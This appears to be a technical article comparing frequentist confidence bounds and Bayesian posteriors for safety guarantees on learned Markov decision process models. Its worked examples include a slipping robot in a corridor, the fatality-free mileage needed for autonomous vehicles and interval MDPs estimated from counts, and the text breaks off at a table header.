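# Confidence sets and Bayesian posteriors in safety guarantees for learned transition models

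## What is unknown, and three ways to state a guarantee about it

A safety guarantee for a robot, a vehicle or a software agent usually states that the probability of the system doing something forbidden is at most b. Engineers compute b from a model of how the system and its surroundings behave, and they mostly estimate that model from data. This leaves two sources of uncertainty. The model gives only probabilities, so the system may fail even if the model is exactly right, and the model itself may be wrong. Statisticians have more than one way to express uncertainty about a model, and the resulting guarantees can look the same, with the same b and the same 95% level, but give different assurances to whoever switches the system on.

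The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the standard definition, given in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026), an MDP consists of a finite set of states, one of them initial, a finite set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. Together, these distributions form the transition model. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, every possible run of the system has a definite probability. A safety specification sorts the runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, for example "reach the dock without leaving the track". The failure probability f(M) is the chance that one run of the policy in the MDP M violates the specification. Much of the literature works with success probabilities or rewards instead, so a lower bound there corresponds to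 an upper bound on failure here.

### A corridor with one unknown number

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A robot starts at the left end of a corridor and must take five steps to reach the right end. Its policy is to move right every time. At each step it slips off the track with probability p, which ends the run. The robot succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁵, so its failure probability is f = 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 0.096 when p = 0.02.

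An engineer who knows that p is exactly 0.02 still cannot tell whether the next run will succeed, and watching another thousand runs would not help. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Not knowing p is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about something that has a definite value. (In work on MDPs, the two are also called "internal" and "parametric" uncertainty, as in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023).) Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decision-making under uncertainty* that ordinary MDPs capture aleatoric uncertainty well enough but do not account robustly for epistemic uncertainty, because the definition of an MDP takes every transition probability as given.

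More data shrinks only the epistemic part of the uncertainty. If the robot slips twice in 100 observed steps, a standard 95% upper limit on p, explained below, is 0.062, which puts the failure probability at up to 0.27. With 200 slips in 10,000 steps, the same slip rate, the limit on p falls to about 0.022 and the limit on failure to about 0.11. If p really is 0.02, a correct upper bound on the failure probability can't go below 0.096, however many more steps are observed. Reducing the failure probability further requires drying the floor or changing the policy.

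*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways of estimating transition probabilities from counts. All three converge to the true values as visits to each transition increase, but only one comes with a statistical guarantee after a finite number of visits. That method builds intervals with a stated error rate.

### The confidence statement

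Write D for the data and δ for the error rate that the engineer is willing to accept. Statement 1, the confidence statement, is

Pr[ f(M) ≤ b(D) | M ] ≥ 1 − δ, for every M.

The bar means that the true model M is held fixed while the data D vary, and b(D) is the bound the procedure returns for those data. The inequality involves no prior and must hold whichever model is the true one.

One suitable procedure for the corridor is to fix the number of steps at 100 beforehand, count the slips, and report the value of p at which that many slips or fewer would occur with probability 5%. For two slips, that value is 0.0616. The procedure reports a number below the true p only when the count is among the lowest results, which together have a probability of at most 5% at the true p. This procedure gives the one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is commonly used to learn MDPs from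 counts. Since f rises with p, the bound on failure is b = 1 − (1 − 0.0616)⁵, or about 0.27.

A procedure's coverage is the fraction of data sets for which it gives a correct answer, and it depends on the true value of p. If p is 0.05, the limit is below p only when the count is zero or one, so the coverage is 96.3%. If p is 0.02, the coverage is 100%, because even a count of zero gives a limit of about 0.03. The coverage is at least 95% for every possible value of p.

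A real model has many unknown probabilities, and here the general notion is a confidence set: a set C(D) of models, computed from the data, with

Pr[ M ∈ C(D) | M ] ≥ 1 − δ, for every M.

A confidence set C(D) gives a bound on the probability of failure. The bound, b(D), is the policy's largest failure probability under any model in C(D). Whenever the set contains the true model M, the true failure probability f(M) is at most b(D), so the bound holds with at least the same confidence as the set. A policy's worst value over a set of models is called its robust value.

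The set is most often an interval MDP, in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. The procedure splits δ among the unknown transitions, so that with probability 1 − δ all the intervals are right at once. The set contains every model that respects these limits and whose probabilities out of each state and action sum to one. The last condition limits how bad the worst case can be. If the robot can also stall, the limits for one cell might be 0.80 to 0.95 for advancing, 0.03 to 0.15 for stalling and 0.01 to 0.06 for slipping. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find the worst case. Every outcome starts at its lower limit, which uses 0.84 of the probability. The remaining 0.16 goes to the outcomes in order, worst first. Slipping rises to its limit of 0.06, stalling takes what is left and reaches 0.14, and advancing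 stays at 0.80. Repeating this calculation for every state until the values settle gives the robust value of the policy.

Petrik and Russell (2019) point out in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that the bound from a confidence set is valid for all policies simultaneously, so an engineer can look at the data before choosing a policy. They also think that this is more than most people need and that it makes the bounds unnecessarily conservative.

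Guarantees of this form are called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the reported value is within a margin ε of the true value with a chosen confidence. "Approximately" refers to the margin, and "probably" refers to the confidence, which concerns the randomness of the sample.

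### Misreading a computed interval

The 95% confidence level concerns the procedure before the data come in. The engineer therefore cannot conclude from the computed bound of 0.27 that there is a 95% probability that this robot fails in at most 27% of its runs. Jerzy Neyman, who set out the theory of confidence intervals in 1937, asked whether one could attach the stated probability to an interval already computed, and answered that one obviously could not.

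The best-known illustration is the lost submarine, which *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) takes from the older statistical literature. A ten-metre submersible lies somewhere on the seabed, with a rescue hatch exactly in the middle. Two bubbles rise from independent random points along its length. Each bubble is equally likely to come up on either side of the hatch, so the interval between them contains the hatch half the time and is a valid 50% confidence interval.

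If the bubbles surface nine metres apart, at 0.5 and 9.5, the hatch must lie between 4.5 and 5.5, because no bubble can be more than five metres from it. The "50%" interval is therefore certain to contain the hatch. If they surface at 1 and 1.5 instead, the interval is half a metre wide, and only about 5% of pairs that close together have the hatch between them. Reading the interval as a 50% chance is therefore too low in the first case and too high in the second. The same problem occurs at higher confidence levels. With six bubbles, the interval from the first to the last has a coverage of about 97%, but when all six surface within half a metre of each other, it contains the hatch in only about 5% of such samples.

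Morey and colleagues also give a deliberately silly procedure that adapts well to safety. In the safety version, we roll a twenty-sided die and report that the failure probability is zero if the die lands on 1, and at most one otherwise. For any system that can fail, this bound is correct 95% of the time, so it satisfies the confidence statement with δ = 0.05, even though every report of zero is false.

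Nobody would use the die, but it shows what a regulator can and cannot conclude from a confidence level. On average, at most 5% of the bounds are false across all the systems the regulator examines, which is a useful guarantee. But the regulator will approve only the systems with low bounds, and the rate of false bounds among those can be higher, as with the die, where it is 100%.

Researchers as well as beginners make this mistake. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues asked 120 researchers and 442 students of psychology to judge six interpretations of a confidence interval. Morey and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the misunderstanding is pervasive among researchers.

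### The posterior statement

If what the deployer wants is a probability about this particular robot, someone has to supply a prior: a probability distribution over models that expresses what they believed before the data. Statement 2, the posterior statement, is

Pr[ f(M) ≤ b | D ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The notation is nearly the same as before, but with M and D swapped across the conditioning bar. As Petrik and Russell explain, a frequentist treats the data set as the random variable and conditions on the true model, while a Bayesian treats the model as random and conditions on the data set.

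For a single unknown probability p, the usual prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), with density proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1). Observing k slips in n steps multiplies this by p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), so the posterior is Beta(α + k, β + n − k), with mean (α + k)/(α + β + n). The parameters behave like counts from an earlier experiment. For example, two slips in 100 steps turn the flat prior Beta(1, 1) into Beta(3, 99), with mean 0.029. When a step can end in more than two ways, a Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta, with one parameter for each possible next state, and the update again adds the counts. If a robot advanced 90 times, stalled 8 times and slipped twice, Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) becomes Dirichlet(91, 9, 3).

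Under Beta(3, 99) there is a 95% probability that p is below 0.0610, so with 95% posterior probability the robot fails in at most 27.0% of runs. The confidence procedure gave 27.2% from the same data. Perezgonzalez (2017), in a comment on the paper by Morey and colleagues, raises the possibility that the distinction makes no real difference in practice when the priors are uninformative, and in this corridor the two bounds are nearly equal. If the engineer instead starts from Beta(1, 99), equivalent to the flat prior plus 98 imagined steps without a slip, the posterior becomes Beta(3, 197) and the bound on failure drops to 14.7%, even though the floor is the same. Whether to believe the lower bound depends on whether the engineer had a good reason to add those 98 steps, which can't be determined from the 100 real ones.

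The Bayesian counterpart of a confidence set is a credible set, which has posterior probability at least 1 − δ given the observed data. The interval from 0 to 0.0610 is an example. Taking the worst failure probability over a credible set gives a posterior statement, by the same argument as for confidence sets. A Bayesian can also work directly with the posterior distribution of f. This is the percentile criterion, which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces to Delage and Mannor. It selects the policy with the best performance level that it reaches with posterior probability 1 − δ. According to *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019), setting δ to zero optimises the worst case, and setting it to one half optimises the median.

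A guarantee depends on which summary of the posterior it uses. The average failure probability under Beta(3, 99) is 0.136, about half the 95% bound. The worst case over all models the flat prior allows is 1, because that prior does not rule out a floor on which the robot always slips. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) treat the average, the percentile and the worst case as different risk measures applied to the same random quantity, the return of a policy under an uncertain model. They show that when the unknown model stays the same throughout a run, as the corridor floor does, finding the best policy for the average or for a percentile is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient general method. They also show that, among a broad class of risk measures, only the worst case and the best case can be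 computed by the usual state-by-state recursion. This is a good practical reason to compute robust values over a set even when the set comes from a posterior.

### The new-environment statement

So far there has been one corridor with one p. A company that sells the robot has a different problem, since each customer has a different floor. Let Q be the distribution from which environments come. The robot's policy stays the same and M varies from building to building. Statement 3, the new-environment statement, bounds what happens in the next building, and it comes in two versions that people often run together:

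E[ f(M) ] ≤ a, for M drawn from Q (the average)

Pr[ f(M) ≤ b ] ≥ 1 − ε, for M drawn from Q (the share).

If nine in ten of one company's buildings have dry floors with p = 0.001 and the tenth has a polished floor with p = 0.1, its robot fails in about 0.5% of runs on the dry floors and 41% on the polished ones, an average of 4.5%. If a second company's buildings all have floors with p = 0.0092, its robot also fails in 4.5% of runs. But the failure rate exceeds 5% in a tenth of the first company's buildings and in none of the second's. A bound on the average only loosely limits the share of buildings with a high failure rate. For example, an average of 4.5% is compatible with 45% of buildings having a failure probability of 10%.

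The appropriate version depends on who bears the failures. An insurer that covers the whole fleet pays according to the average failure rate. For a customer with a polished floor, the 41% applies every week, however well the policy does on dry floors elsewhere. The average also tends to make learned policies look too good. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) observe in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* that training for the best expected reward across environments often yields strong average but poor worst-case performance. Their guarantee bounds the violation risk, which is the share of environments in which the policy misses its stated performance level.

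Nobody knows Q exactly either, so in practice both versions sit inside a confidence statement about the sampled environments. For the share, the form in the multi-task paper that supplied the corridor is

Pr[ share of environments that meet the level ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability covers both the draw of the test environments and the luck of the runs within each. In their corridor they sample 250 values of p, run the policy 1,000 times for each, and set 1 − δ to 0.99. This makes three probabilities in one sentence: the chance of success within an environment, the share of environments that reach the required chance, and the confidence in the estimate of that share.

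For the average, *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) gives a bound of the same kind. With probability 1 − δ over N training environments, the expected cost in new environments is at most the average training cost plus

√[ (KL(P, P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / 2N ].

Here P is the distribution over policies that training produces, P₀ is a distribution over policies fixed before training, and KL measures how far P has moved from P₀. With 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the extra term is at least 0.066 on a cost scale from 0 to 1. The literature calls P₀ a prior, which is easy to confuse with the prior over models in the posterior statement. This bound still holds when P₀ is badly chosen, though it becomes loose, whereas a bad prior over models can make a posterior statement badly misleading.

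Q describes real variation among buildings, so it is not a prior over one building's floor, although it looks like one. Visiting more buildings improves the estimate of Q but doesn't make the buildings more alike. Once the robot is in a particular corridor, p has a single unknown value, and every step it takes there helps to estimate that value. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) makes the general point that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the modelling context. If the robot slips ten times in its first fifty steps in a new building, a guarantee that covers 99% of buildings is still true of buildings in general, but it is a poor guide to this one.

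## Autonomous vehicles: how many miles without a fatality

Safety claims for self-driving cars often rest on a simple transition model in which the car is either still driving or has had a fatal crash. The only unknown is p, the probability of a fatality in the next mile. The usual analysis assumes that p is the same for every mile and that miles are independent, so this is the same model as the robot's corridor, with hundreds of millions of steps. Testing is difficult because p should be tiny. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A car that matches them has p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and a test of ten million miles will probably end without a fatality even if the car is several times worse than that.

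### Two bounds from a clean record

Suppose a car has driven n miles without a fatality. A car with fatality probability p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of managing that. The classical bound b is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to δ:

(1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so b = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For small b this is close to ln(1/δ)/n, or about 3/n at 95% confidence.

A Bayesian who starts from the flat prior Beta(1, 1) ends with the posterior Beta(1, n + 1), under which p exceeds b with probability (1 − b)^(n+1). Setting that equal to δ gives

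b = 1 − δ^(1/(n+1)).

The flat prior is therefore worth exactly one extra clean mile. In the corridor, the same single step separated the limits 0.0616 and 0.0610.

The best-known mileage figure comes from a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, which used the classical method. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) compares it with several Bayesian calculations. Under the classical analysis, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to support the claim, at the 95% level, that it is at least as safe as a human driver. This distance is 2.996 divided by the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatalities per mile. A Bayesian analysis with a flat prior requires one mile less.

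The two 95% figures mean different things, as in the corridor example. At most 5% of the designs that are worse than human drivers would pass the classical test, but this does not determine what share of the passing designs are worse than human drivers.

The posterior figure applies to the car being tested, but only for someone who holds the prior. Under a flat prior on p, the probability before testing that the car is as safe as a human is about one in 92 million, and the expected rate is one fatality every two miles. Nobody who lets a car onto a public road believes that. The flat prior is a convention, and so is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests for such problems. The Jeffreys prior lowers the requirement to about 176 million miles, almost 100 million fewer than the flat prior, though both are meant to be neutral. Zhao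 and colleagues warn that with few or no failures the conclusion depends heavily on such choices, because the data can't correct them.

### The worst prior that fits

Their remedy is conservative Bayesian inference, a method that researchers first developed for conventional safety-critical software, such as nuclear protection systems. The assessor does not have to supply a complete prior. It is enough to state the parts that evidence supports, and in this case there are two:

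Pr(p ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(p ≥ p₀) = 1.

The engineering goal ε is the rate that the developers were trying to achieve, and θ is the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that they achieved it. No car can have a rate below the floor p₀, because tyres and engines sometimes fail even when the software is perfect. In the main example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, so ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and p₀ = 10⁻¹⁵.

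Infinitely many complete priors satisfy these two conditions. The method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior probability for the claim p ≤ b. When the record is clean, this prior can be found by hand. The posterior weight of each possible value of p is proportional to its prior weight times (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The claim's posterior probability is lowest when the values of p that satisfy the claim make the clean record as unlikely as possible and the values that violate it make the record as likely as possible.

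The weight θ must lie somewhere between the floor and ε, and it does the claim least good at the top of that range, at ε itself. The remaining weight, 1 − θ, must lie above ε. Any of it placed between ε and b would support the claim, so the worst prior has none there. Above b, it does the most damage as close to b as possible, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The worst prior therefore has just two points, with weight θ at ε and weight 1 − θ at b (strictly, a hair above b). The posterior probability of the claim is then

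θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ ].

Setting this to 0.95 means that the odds in favour of the claim must reach 19 to 1. They start at θ/(1 − θ), and n clean miles multiply them by [(1 − ε)/(1 − b)]ⁿ, which for rates this small is very nearly e^(n(b − ε)). Solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[ 0.95(1 − θ) / (0.05θ) ] / (b − ε).

With θ = 0.9 the logarithm is 0.747. Dividing by 1.079 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical figure. With θ = 0.1 the logarithm is 5.14 and the answer is 476 million miles. Both agree with the mileages that Zhao and colleagues report, and the formula fills in the values between them:

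| Prior confidence θ that the goal is met | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.8 | 144 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | 0 |

The conservative and classical mileages cross at a θ of about one half. An assessor who gives the car a 10% chance of being extremely safe needs more miles than one who starts from a flat prior, because the flat prior puts nearly all its weight on cars that are easy to rule out. These cars kill someone at least once every thousand miles, so testing would expose them within a day. By contrast, the worst prior puts all its doubt on a car at b, which can drive tens of millions of miles without a fatality.

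The zero in the last row is also correct, because an assessor who is already 95% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver is at least 95% sure that it is as safe as one.

After 69 million miles without a fatality, most of the assurance comes from the prior. A car with a fatality rate of exactly b would complete that distance without a fatality 47% of the time, so a classical analyst could claim only 53% confidence. The road test has roughly doubled the odds, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. A regulator who accepted 69 million such miles from every manufacturer would pass nearly half of the designs whose fatality rates are just above the limit. That policy would be acceptable if nine designs in ten really do meet the engineering goal, but not otherwise.

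### No support below the engineering goal

If the same assessor wants to claim that the car is 200 times safer than a human driver, no amount of driving will help, because the claimed bound b is now below ε. The partial prior puts weight θ at or below ε but doesn't specify how much of it lies below b, so all of that weight could lie between b and ε. In that case the claim has probability zero before the test, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero however many miles the car drives without a fatality.

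The required number of miles, n, grows without limit as the claimed bound b approaches the goal ε, because the denominator in its formula, b − ε, goes to zero. With θ = 0.9, the conservative method needs more miles than the classical one for any bound less than about 1.33 times ε. The classical bound and the flat prior have no such barrier, and each gives a smaller b with every additional mile. The flat prior can do this because it assigns a definite probability to every range of p below ε, although nobody has supplied evidence about those ranges. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, an extended version of the earlier paper, present the barrier as a strength of the method because it keeps the conclusion consistent with the limited beliefs the assessor started with. An assessor who has evidence for a lower rate can move the barrier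 by adding that evidence as a further condition on the prior.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

The reduction from 275 to 69 million miles depends entirely on θ, which is a judgement that a manufacturer has a strong incentive to set high.

Zhao and colleagues reply that an assessor can base θ on earlier systems that passed similar verification. The assessor estimates the fraction that turned out to be free of safety faults after long operation, then lowers it to allow for doubts about the data. Failure-free simulation can then raise it. They have in mind cars in which a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the vehicle, backs up the machine-learning software. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional means. Zhao and colleagues also argue that the usual alternative involves more judgement, since a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible range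 of p. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, add that formal protocols exist for eliciting such numbers from experts, and that nuclear risk assessments have used them. Where several values of θ are defensible, they recommend checking whether the conclusion changes between them.

The reply is convincing as a comparison with complete priors, but less so as a defence of θ = 0.9 for this goal. Confirming by driving alone that even one earlier car had reached 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 27 billion fatality-free miles, so there cannot yet be a track record of cars known to have met the goal. The confidence has to come from the argument about the safety subsystem, and how to support strong enough prior beliefs is still an unsolved problem, according to the 2019 paper. A less ambitious goal makes the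 argument easier and adds few miles. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the car is ten times safer than a human driver, the requirement rises from 69 to 76 million miles. Lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.8 adds ten times as many miles, as the table shows, so a sceptical regulator should focus on θ.

### The mileage that now exists

In 2020 Zhao and colleagues put the autonomous driving of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, at more than 20 million miles, far short of the classical requirement of 275 million. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, gives the company's total in September 2026 as 271 million miles without a driver. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), the fleet adds about 50 million miles every quarter. At that rate, it would drive 275 million miles in about a year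 and a half.

The formulas assume fatality-free miles driven by one unchanging system, which is not the same as total mileage. If all 271 million miles did qualify, the classical 95% bound would be 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ fatalities per mile, which narrowly fails to meet the human benchmark. Under the conservative method, the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver would be 99.4% for an assessor who began with θ = 0.9 and 67% for one who began with θ = 0.1.

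A single fatality in that distance would raise the classical bound to about 1.75 × 10⁻⁸. For the assessor with θ = 0.9, it would cut the conservative probability from 99.4% to about 0.002%, because it changes the worst prior. While the record is clean, that prior puts the weight θ at the goal ε, and the floor p₀ has no effect. After a fatality, the good car least likely to produce the record is one at the floor, which would have a fatal crash once in 10¹⁵ miles. The worst prior therefore moves all of θ to the floor, and the value of p₀ determines the result.

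This assessor would need about 1.56 billion miles in total, with no further death, to get back to 95%, compared with 435 million for someone using the flat prior. At the current pace, driving 1.56 billion miles would take nearly eight years. Zhao and colleagues argue that requiring so many more miles serves public safety, because their approach keeps unwittingly optimistic assumptions out of the prior. But much of the increase comes from how little the assessor stated about the prior. Someone with evidence that even excellent cars have a fatality rate well above 10⁻¹⁵ could raise the prior's lower bound and get back to 95% much sooner.

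For more frequent events, the choice of prior hardly matters. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) relays Waymo's claim of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a reduction of 82%, which implies that about 185 occurred. For that count, the 95% upper limit is about 209, and the limits under the flat and Jeffreys priors differ by roughly half a crash.

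### A new version or a new city

Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars change, and so do the places where they drive. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a car that has driven n_A clean miles as version A and is then updated to version B. They treat a move to another city the same way. The assessor states a probability φ that B is no worse than A, and the method again finds the worst prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs, this time a joint prior over the two unknown rates.

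If φ is exactly 1, the 69 million clean miles on version A count in full, and with θ = 0.9 version B needs no testing of its own. If φ is 0.99, version B needs about 19 million clean miles, and if φ is 0.8, it needs around 170 million, far more than version A did. The paper acknowledges that this looks paradoxical, since the assessor has both a clean record and a favourable opinion of the update. But the 90% confidence in the engineering goal was for version A, and it carries over to version B only through φ.

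More driving on the old version, A, can even increase the mileage required of the new version, B. The worst prior includes a case in which A is almost perfect and B is just over the limit. As A's clean record grows very long, the best explanation for it is that A is almost perfect, so this case gains weight. For φ = 0.8, the mileage required of B first falls as n_A grows and then rises without limit. For φ = 0.99, there is a range between the fall and the rise where B needs no testing, and that range includes n_A = 271 million miles.

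To carry its mileage over from one release to the next, a company needs good evidence that the new release is no less safe than the old one. A falling rate of disengagements, when a human driver takes over, is not sufficient evidence. Zhao and colleagues point out that an update can make the software worse even when the overall trend is improving, and a forecast based on past data won't reflect a bad update until the next failure. Better software may also make human supervisors less alert, so that they more often fail to take over when they should.

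### When the miles are not independent

All of these calculations multiply per-mile probabilities as if the miles were independent, but real failures can cluster. A sudden change in road conditions can cause a car to make several mistakes in a row. A fleet that drives mostly in easy conditions can also build up a long clean record that is weak evidence of its safety in hard ones.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for this with a model that has one extra parameter, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n trials without a failure becomes

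(1 − p) · [ 1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p) ]^(n−1).

When λ = p, the trials are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. When λ is greater than p, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. In the extreme case λ = 1, every trial repeats the outcome of the one before, so the chance of a clean record is 1 − p for any n. A system that is over the limit then passes almost every test, however long the test is.

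An assessor who does not believe in this extreme may still give some probability d to positive correlation of unknown strength. The worst prior then places the weight d on a system just over the limit with λ = 1. A clean record is never evidence against that system, so confidence in the claim cannot rise above about θ/(θ + d). For the car with θ = 0.9, a d of 1% raises the requirement from 69 million to about 82 million miles, and a d of 4% raises it to about 207 million. At d = 5% the ceiling is 94.7%, so no clean record, however long, can support the claim at 95% confidence.

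Salako and Zhao prove that, for any positive d, confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero as clean tests accumulate. For the car with a doubt of 1%, confidence would drop back below 95% after about 14 billion miles. By then even a car that meets the engineering goal would probably have had a fatal crash, so a clean record would start to suggest a fault in the testing. This decline takes too many miles to matter for road vehicles, but the ceiling on confidence applies from the start. Doubt about negative correlation, where failures tend to alternate with successes, makes no noticeable difference when the record is clean.

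Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show how large the effect of doubting independence can be. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the 99% bound on the failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ for an assessor who is certain that the tests are independent. With 0.35% doubt about independence, the bound is 0.1, more than 2,000 times as high. They also find that a few isolated failures can eventually strengthen the reliability claim, because perfectly correlated tests would either all pass or all fail. In their autonomous-vehicle example, confidence after some failures eventually approaches certainty, but this takes many more miles.

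The ceiling depends on the case λ = 1, which the worst prior includes only because the assessor put no limit on the strength of the correlation. If there were evidence that a failure is followed by another at most half the time, the chance that a correlated car at the limit b keeps a clean record would be about e^(−bn/2). That chance shrinks with distance, so the ceiling would disappear. It is therefore worth looking for such evidence before the test. Salako and Zhao likewise advise assessors to rule out explanations for a clean record other than safety, such as unrepresentatively easy test cases or a checking procedure that misses failures.

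### More detailed beliefs and less detailed records

A partial prior can contain more than a goal and a floor. Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider an assessor who divides the range of possible failure probabilities into any number of intervals and assigns a probability to each, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Every complete prior that matches these probabilities defines its own inference problem, and their theorem gives the worst answer among these problems. As the intervals become finer, that answer approaches the one from an ordinary complete prior.

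They use the result to measure how much of a conventional answer comes from the shape of the prior. Suppose that a piece of software must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. Under the flat prior, that chance after k successes and no failures is (k + 1)/(k + 47), so 4,602 successes are enough. Now keep only the probabilities that the flat prior assigns to a failure rate below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The worst prior with the same three probabilities requires 46,861 successes. The flat prior therefore reduces the testing by about nine-tenths, and this reduction comes from details of the prior that few assessors could defend.

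This claim is about future demands, whereas the mileage calculations bounded p, and each claim has its own worst prior. An assessor who wants the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand must therefore calculate it separately. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing the worst prior for one claim gives an overly optimistic answer for another.

Failure logs can also be incomplete. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor inside an autonomous vehicle that repeatedly decides whether to intervene. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger, and some logs record a failure without its type. The assessor starts with the same numbers as before, 90% confidence in a goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵. As long as no failures occur, the assessor needs the same number of decisions whether or not the log would record the type of failure.

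If the log records one failure but not its type, a finite number of further clean decisions restores the assessor's confidence. If the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, and the assessor has set a floor only on the total failure rate, confidence drops to zero and stays there. This happens because the beliefs stated so far allow for a good monitor whose rare failures are all missed dangers. The worst prior places all of θ on such a monitor, and a false alarm rules it out. Confidence becomes recoverable once the assessor can justify a separate floor for each type of failure. The vaguer log gives a more favourable answer only because it omits the failure type, which would have exposed this gap in the prior.

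## A robot model learned as intervals: the frequentist guarantee

The mileage calculations involved one unknown number and no decisions. A robot that chooses its actions has an unknown probability distribution for every state and action, and few assessors could defend a prior over all of them. The usual alternative, which needs no prior, is to count how often each transition occurs and turn the counts into an interval MDP that contains the true model with confidence 1 − δ. Engineers then look for the policy with the lowest worst-case failure probability across all the models in the interval MDP.

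For missions without a time limit, this only became practical in 2019. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) report that an earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee would have to simulate even a 12-state system for longer than the age of the universe before updating a single value. Their method often took minutes, partly because it keeps a count for every transition and gives each one its own interval.

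### From counts to a bound

A robot moves right along a corridor of 50 cells. In each cell, it either advances or topples off the track. The floor surface can differ between cells, so there are 50 state-action pairs and 100 unknown transition probabilities. The engineer accepts an error rate of δ = 0.05.

The engineer first collects 1,000 samples of the move in every cell. In an MDP the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a cell's 1,000 outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, even if they come from different runs. In a simulator the engineer may be able to start the robot in any cell, but a physical robot usually restarts from the beginning, so it collects few samples in the cells it seldom reaches. A cell with no samples gets the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot never topples in the 50,000 samples.

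All 100 intervals have to be right at the same time. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their error rates, so the engineer gives each interval γ = δ/100 = 0.0005. The union bound doesn't require the errors to be independent, which matters here because the advances and topples in a cell add up to 1,000, so an error in one count is an error in the other.

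The simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the true probability within

√[ ln(2/γ) / 2N ]

of the observed frequency, where N is the number of samples. With N = 1,000 the half-width is 0.064, so the probability of toppling in a cell could be as high as 0.064. Hoeffding's half-width is the same for every frequency, because the inequality allows for the largest variance that a yes-or-no outcome can have, which occurs at a probability of one half. An event that never happened in 1,000 trials must have a much smaller variance.

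The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. For an event with a count of zero, the upper limit here is 0.0083, the value of p at which (1 − p)ᴺ = γ/2. This version is two-sided, so each end gets half of the error rate γ. The solver may need either end, since a transition that is dangerous for one policy can be helpful for another.

In the worst model that these intervals allow, every cell has the highest possible chance of toppling the robot. The bound on the probability of failure is 1 − (1 − 0.064)⁵⁰ = 0.96 with Hoeffding and 1 − (1 − 0.0083)⁵⁰ = 0.34 with Clopper–Pearson, from the same data. The table also includes the Wilson interval with a continuity correction, which Schnitzer and colleagues use in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. This interval relies on a normal approximation, and its coverage can fall below the stated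 level for very rare transitions.

| Interval | Upper limit per cell | Failure bound over 50 cells | Clean samples per cell for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
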